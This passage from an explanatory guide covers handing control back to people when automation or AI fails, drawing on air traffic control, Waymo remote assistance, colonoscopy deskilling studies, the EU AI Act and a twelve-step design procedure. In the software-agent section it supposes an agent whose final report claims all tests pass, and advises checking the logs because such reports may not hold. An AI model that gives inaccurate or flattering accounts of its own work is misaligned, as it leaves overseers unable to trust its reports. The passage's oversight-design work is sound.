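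In the controller's case, suppose the aid stops because of the doubt about C's altitude, and the controller turns A 25 degrees to the right by radio. C's pilot then confirms 37,000 feet, and the two sources match again. The aid should not put "climb to 37,000 feet" back on the screen or treat A's new heading as its planned route. After 30 seconds of consistent data, it could display "Advice available. C confirmed at 37,000 feet. A is on your heading, 25 degrees right of its route." If the controller presses the key, the aid calculates a way to bring A back to its original route from its current position. If the altitudes differ again before the controller presses the key, the message disappears, C's label shows both values again, and the 30 seconds start again.

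## Fallback when the failed system is an AI model

The computers on flight 447 rejected the bad airspeeds and disconnected the autopilot, so the pilots knew that something had failed. An AI model may fail without such a signal. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and it then produces an answer to almost any input, even one unlike any of the examples. If the conflict-resolution aid were a model trained on recorded traffic, it could recommend a climb into aircraft C's path while every sensor, computer and data link was working normally.

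### How AI failures change the choice

Older automation can be wrong without raising an alarm, as the icing displays were, but learned models commonly fail this way. A takeover from a learned model therefore often starts when a person or a separate program detects a bad output. The model's advice is then probably wrong, and the break-even rule favours removing it. The rule may not favour removal when the takeover follows a crashed server or a broken link.

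Switching to status information helps less than it does with older systems, because the same model may have produced the warning and the labels as well as the recommendation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) ranks displays by how strongly they push a user towards a conclusion, and puts any AI output that filters or interprets data at least halfway up the scale. A fallback therefore needs some information the model has not processed, such as the raw radar track or the camera picture.

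Jalaeian and colleagues also want displays to show where the automation is wrong about its surroundings, even when the automation cannot detect the error. In their example, mud on a driverless car's sensors makes a clear road look full of obstacles. A controller could catch a similar error if the display showed the altitude the model had assumed for C next to the radar altitude. The guidelines are based on 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, but nobody has yet shown that following them improves performance.

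A language model's explanations are also harder to check. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people caught an aid's errors by comparing its calculation with a map, but a language model's explanations are in prose. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these models produce invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and cannot reliably signal uncertainty. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up, so even the apparent evidence can be false.

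*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, summarises experiments in which explanations made people accept an AI's answers more often, whether right or wrong. People got better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. At a takeover, a prose explanation should therefore disappear along with the recommendation, because otherwise the controller would still be reading an argument for the climb. A short line that the controller can check, such as "assumed C at 39,000 feet", can remain.

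A model's errors also tend to cluster in unfamiliar or difficult cases, as the wildlife model's did in the photographs it handed over. Many copies of one model can encounter the same unfamiliar case at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis froze and blocked other cars in December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights.

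This can overwhelm the people who are supposed to help. Suppose ten remote workers look after 300 cars and each request takes a minute. If each car normally asks for help once in five hours, requests take up 60 of the workers' 600 minutes each hour. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, requests need 1,800 minutes of work an hour, three times what the workers have. Changing what the workers see on their screens can't solve that. The cars need a way to wait safely without an answer, and the most dangerous requests have to reach the workers first.

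Taking over from an AI agent raises another problem, because an agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps, running commands and choosing each step based on the results of the last. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that, in February 2026, leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. An early mistake can be followed by hundreds of steps that each look sensible, and the agent's latest recommendation depends on all of them. The person taking over needs to know what the agent has done before they can judge that recommendation.

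### What to show first

A takeover screen for an AI system can show a record of what the system did, evidence about the present situation, and the system's proposed next step. Many AI products mix all three in one paragraph of text. The screen should show them separately, because the operator may need the record and the evidence even when the proposal is worthless.

| Person taking over | Record of actions | Evidence | Proposed next step | Show first |
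|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote worker helping a driverless car | "Stopped behind a bus 8 seconds ago" | Live camera view of the bus | "Continue past the bus" | Evidence |
| Clinician without the diagnostic AI | Which images the AI checked, and when it stopped | The images and the patient's findings | "Remove this growth" | Evidence, with a notice that the AI is off |
| Engineer replacing a software agent | Files changed, commands run, anything still running | Test results and the state of the data | "Delete the old table" | Record |

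The remote worker and the clinician can look at the situation directly, but the engineer usually can't make sense of it without knowing what the agent changed, so the record comes first in that case.

### A remote worker and a driverless car

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to preliminary findings by US accident investigators, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

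The car had behaved correctly until the worker answered its question. The worker made one judgement and did not take over the driving, and there was no recommendation for a designer to remove. However, the question required a conclusion and combined two matters, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. It would be better to show the worker the live picture and ask about visible details, such as whether a red light is flashing or an arm is out. If the answers contradict what the car's own sensors detect, the car should stay where it is until a second worker has looked. This would cause a short delay, but a wrong "no" could kill a child. No experiment has tested this arrangement, and stationary cars can cause trouble too, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

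When the car proposes an action, such as "Continue past the bus", the worker should see the proposal only after answering. The evidence that judging first protects people from wrong advice is modest, but a worker who reads the proposal first may look at the picture mainly to confirm it. A delivery robot stuck in an empty corridor, however, can show its proposal straight away because most wrong steps would have minor consequences, as in the mock apartment.

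The record is more urgent after a collision, because before moving the car a remote worker has to know what it hit and whether anyone is still close to it. In the second case that Land Line describes, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 miles an hour but struck a student who was crossing the road quickly, causing minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

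The Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents involving Waymo cars and its buses by January 2026, according to Lung and Carlson. Waymo said software updates had improved its cars' behaviour and that it was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026. A count of passed buses doesn't show which errors were the software's and which were remote workers'. To tell them apart, a company has to log each question sent to a worker, the picture the worker saw and the answer.

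### A clinician who loses a diagnostic AI

A hospital may lose a diagnostic AI for an afternoon because a server is down, or permanently because someone has found a fault in it. Either way, clinicians must then work without it, which they may not have done for months. The most discussed evidence on how well they do this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the video, so its output is status information. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

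*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

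The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less attentive without it.

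The AI may not have caused the drop. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use it, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. The number rose because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

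The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest drop, as one would expect if the initial rate was high partly by luck. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results with the AI switched on are also hard to explain by lost skill alone. The detection rate in those examinations was 25.3 per cent, lower than the unaided rate before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. The rate across all examinations after the AI arrived was 24 per cent. A change in the patients or the workload would lower detection both with and without the AI. So would a loss of attention that the AI only partly made up for, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

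A later trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and the difference between the first and last phases disappeared after adjustment. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change anywhere from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations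 in the last phase.

The Norwegian doctors used the AI for a block of examinations and then stopped, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it, which is closer to a fallback, where the aid is sometimes unavailable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. For trainees, the effect on skill may even be positive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked AI-assisted training to better quality measures later, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

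In a letter that responds to the Polish study and shares its title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish team replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. The audits are worth having whichever study is right, since a hospital cannot judge its fallback without knowing how well its staff perform unaided. However, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one, so the figures will rarely be informative about a single doctor.

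The case for simply scheduling days without AI is weaker. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it. If the AI did lower their detection rate, this much unaided work did not prevent the decline. Practice may help more with feedback, for example if a colleague or the AI reviews the recording afterwards and the doctor learns what they missed.

If the AI stops working during an examination, the doctor should see the ordinary video and a notice that stays on the screen: "Growth detection off since 10:42". Without the notice, a doctor could take the absence of markers to mean that the bowel is healthy, much as the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues seem to have misread withheld estimates. If the server is the only part that has failed, a marker from a few seconds earlier can stay in the record as a place to re-examine.

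If the hospital has withdrawn the AI because it misses a certain kind of growth, patients it helped to clear may need another examination. Their notes may still contain the AI's findings, so the hospital should label those findings with the reason for the withdrawal for the next doctor who reads them. For new patients, the doctor can record a judgement from the images before opening anything the AI produced, since there is usually time.

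### An engineer and a software agent's half-finished job

An AI agent might spend the night moving a shop's customer records to a new database, then stop after changing 40 files and running 300 commands. According to its last message, the work is nearly complete, all tests pass and the next step is to delete the old table. In the morning, an engineer has to decide what to do.

The record, evidence and proposal in the message are all the agent's own account. The engineer can get the record and the evidence from better sources. The computer's log lists the commands that actually ran, and comparing the files shows what changed. Rerunning the tests shows whether they pass, and counting the customers in both tables shows whether any are missing. Only the proposal has to come from the agent, and deleting the old table is the one action that would make a mistake permanent.

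The display should first show the engineer whether anything is still running. The agent may have scheduled a job that will copy more records at noon, much as the air traffic aid had turned aircraft D and not yet turned it back. The display should then list the actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, messaging customers and changing passwords. These few lines would be hard to find in a complete log of 300 commands, so the log should be one click away. The tests should follow this record, and the proposal should stay hidden until the engineer has run at least one check that the agent did not choose.

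The more steps an agent has taken, the more likely it is that at least one was wrong. If each of 300 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Real agents find and fix some of their mistakes, so the true figure may be much higher. Still, the engineer should not assume that the present state is sound because the last few steps look competent. Agents should regularly save a restorable copy of the work along with its test results. The engineer may then find it quicker to go back to the last copy that passes an independent check than to understand everything the agent did after it.

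Lumbroso proposes two habits that would help at a handover. Each report of finished work must name what the agent did not verify, and each important choice should come with a reason that someone else can test. For example, an agent that writes "I kept the newer version" should add "because the older one uses a service we removed", which a reviewer can check. In the database example, a useful report would include "Not verified: customers with two addresses", and the engineer could start by checking those customers.

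The evidence for these habits is thin. Lumbroso describes three of his own projects as illustrations, including a whole mobile application that he supervised without reading its code. A skilled user might have done as well with any method. The projects also went well under one person's continuous supervision, whereas an engineer who takes over may never have seen the job before. A controlled comparison would have to give engineers the same half-finished job, with either the record or the proposal shown first, and measure how long they take and how many planted errors they miss.

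Unlike a controller, the engineer can often stop everything and spend the morning reading, so hiding the proposal does little harm. It could do much more harm if the agent had been repairing a hospital's network during an outage, because the engineer might need the proposal within minutes, along with the list of actions that cannot be undone.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

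- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias requires only awareness of it. A provider might try to meet this duty with a warning in the manual, although Skitka's results with "Verify" labels suggest that such reminders do little. The duty on stopping also leaves the designer to work out what a safe state is for the whole task, because stopping an advisory aid does not stop the aircraft.

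None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the first group includes critical infrastructure and the second includes medical devices, so the diagnostic AI would normally fall under the 2028 date. An agent that moves a shop's customer records is probably not high-risk. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

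Aviation has its own safety law, so Article 14 applies to it indirectly. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU must take the high-risk requirements, including those on oversight, into account when it writes various aviation rules for AI safety components. The Commission must also write matching requirements for machinery, which would include many robots, by August 2028. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning classifies aviation systems by how far they assist or work alongside a person, and sets objectives for explanations and for handling errors. In a 2024 joint paper of principles, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators say that the care an AI system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

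Neither Article 14 nor these two documents settles whether a failed system's advice must stay visible. A designer could argue for removing it to protect against automation bias, or for keeping it to help the overseer understand what went wrong. The closest thing to an answer is BEA's non-binding recommendation about the flight director and the stall warning. Designers therefore have to justify the choice with their own tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the AI Act also has requirements on record keeping, accuracy and robustness. Records kept to meet the first of these could also serve as the takeover log.

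### A design procedure for AI fallback

Designers should take these steps in order, because each uses the results of earlier ones. The note after each step describes the kind of evidence supporting it.

1. List what can start a takeover: a broken link or server, a separate check that catches an error, a person's suspicion, or a decision to withdraw the model. Include cases where many copies fail at once. *Carried over from other automation, with support from the San Francisco blackout.*
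2. Decide how the task stays safe while nobody is in full control, and for how long. If a car can wait for only 20 seconds, a remote worker with a queue is not a fallback. *Carried over.*
3. Give the operator at least one source of information that the model has not processed, and add a check that does not depend on the model. *Carried over; for AI, it rests on guidelines that nobody has tested.*
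4. Estimate the reliability of the advice separately for each cause of takeover, using unfamiliar cases as well as ordinary ones. *AI evidence for the drop in accuracy on the cases a model hands over. The formula is general.*
5. Separate the record, the evidence and the proposal. Take the record from the computer's log and not from the model's account of itself. *Carried over, with illustrations from software agents but no controlled trial.*
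6. Choose what appears first. Start with the evidence if the operator can see the situation directly, and with the record if the system has changed things that the operator cannot see. *A judgement. Experiments with clinicians and AI give some support for showing evidence before advice.*
7. Decide for each cause whether the proposal appears. Hide it when someone suspects the model or when the cause is unknown. After a link or server fault, show it if its reliability passes the break-even test. *AI evidence that wrong output does harm. The evidence from moving vehicles comes from older automation.*
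8. Remove prose explanations along with the proposal, and keep only statements that the operator can check in the time available. *AI evidence, from people who were not taking over from anything.*
9. Write the message that appears when the AI's output is missing, and make sure that operators do not read the gap as good news. *AI evidence, from the clinicians whose AI withheld its estimates.*
10. Test the whole arrangement on people who do the job, with one surprise takeover each, including one in which the model is wrong and no alarm sounds. *Carried over.*
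11. Measure unaided performance regularly, and give feedback on unaided practice. *AI evidence, but the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skill declines.*
12. Set the conditions for bringing the advice back. Consistent input data are enough after a sensor fault. After a model error, the model should first pass a test on new cases of the kind it got wrong, and the operator should still have to accept its return. *Carried over from flight 447, except for the test on new cases, which is a judgement.*
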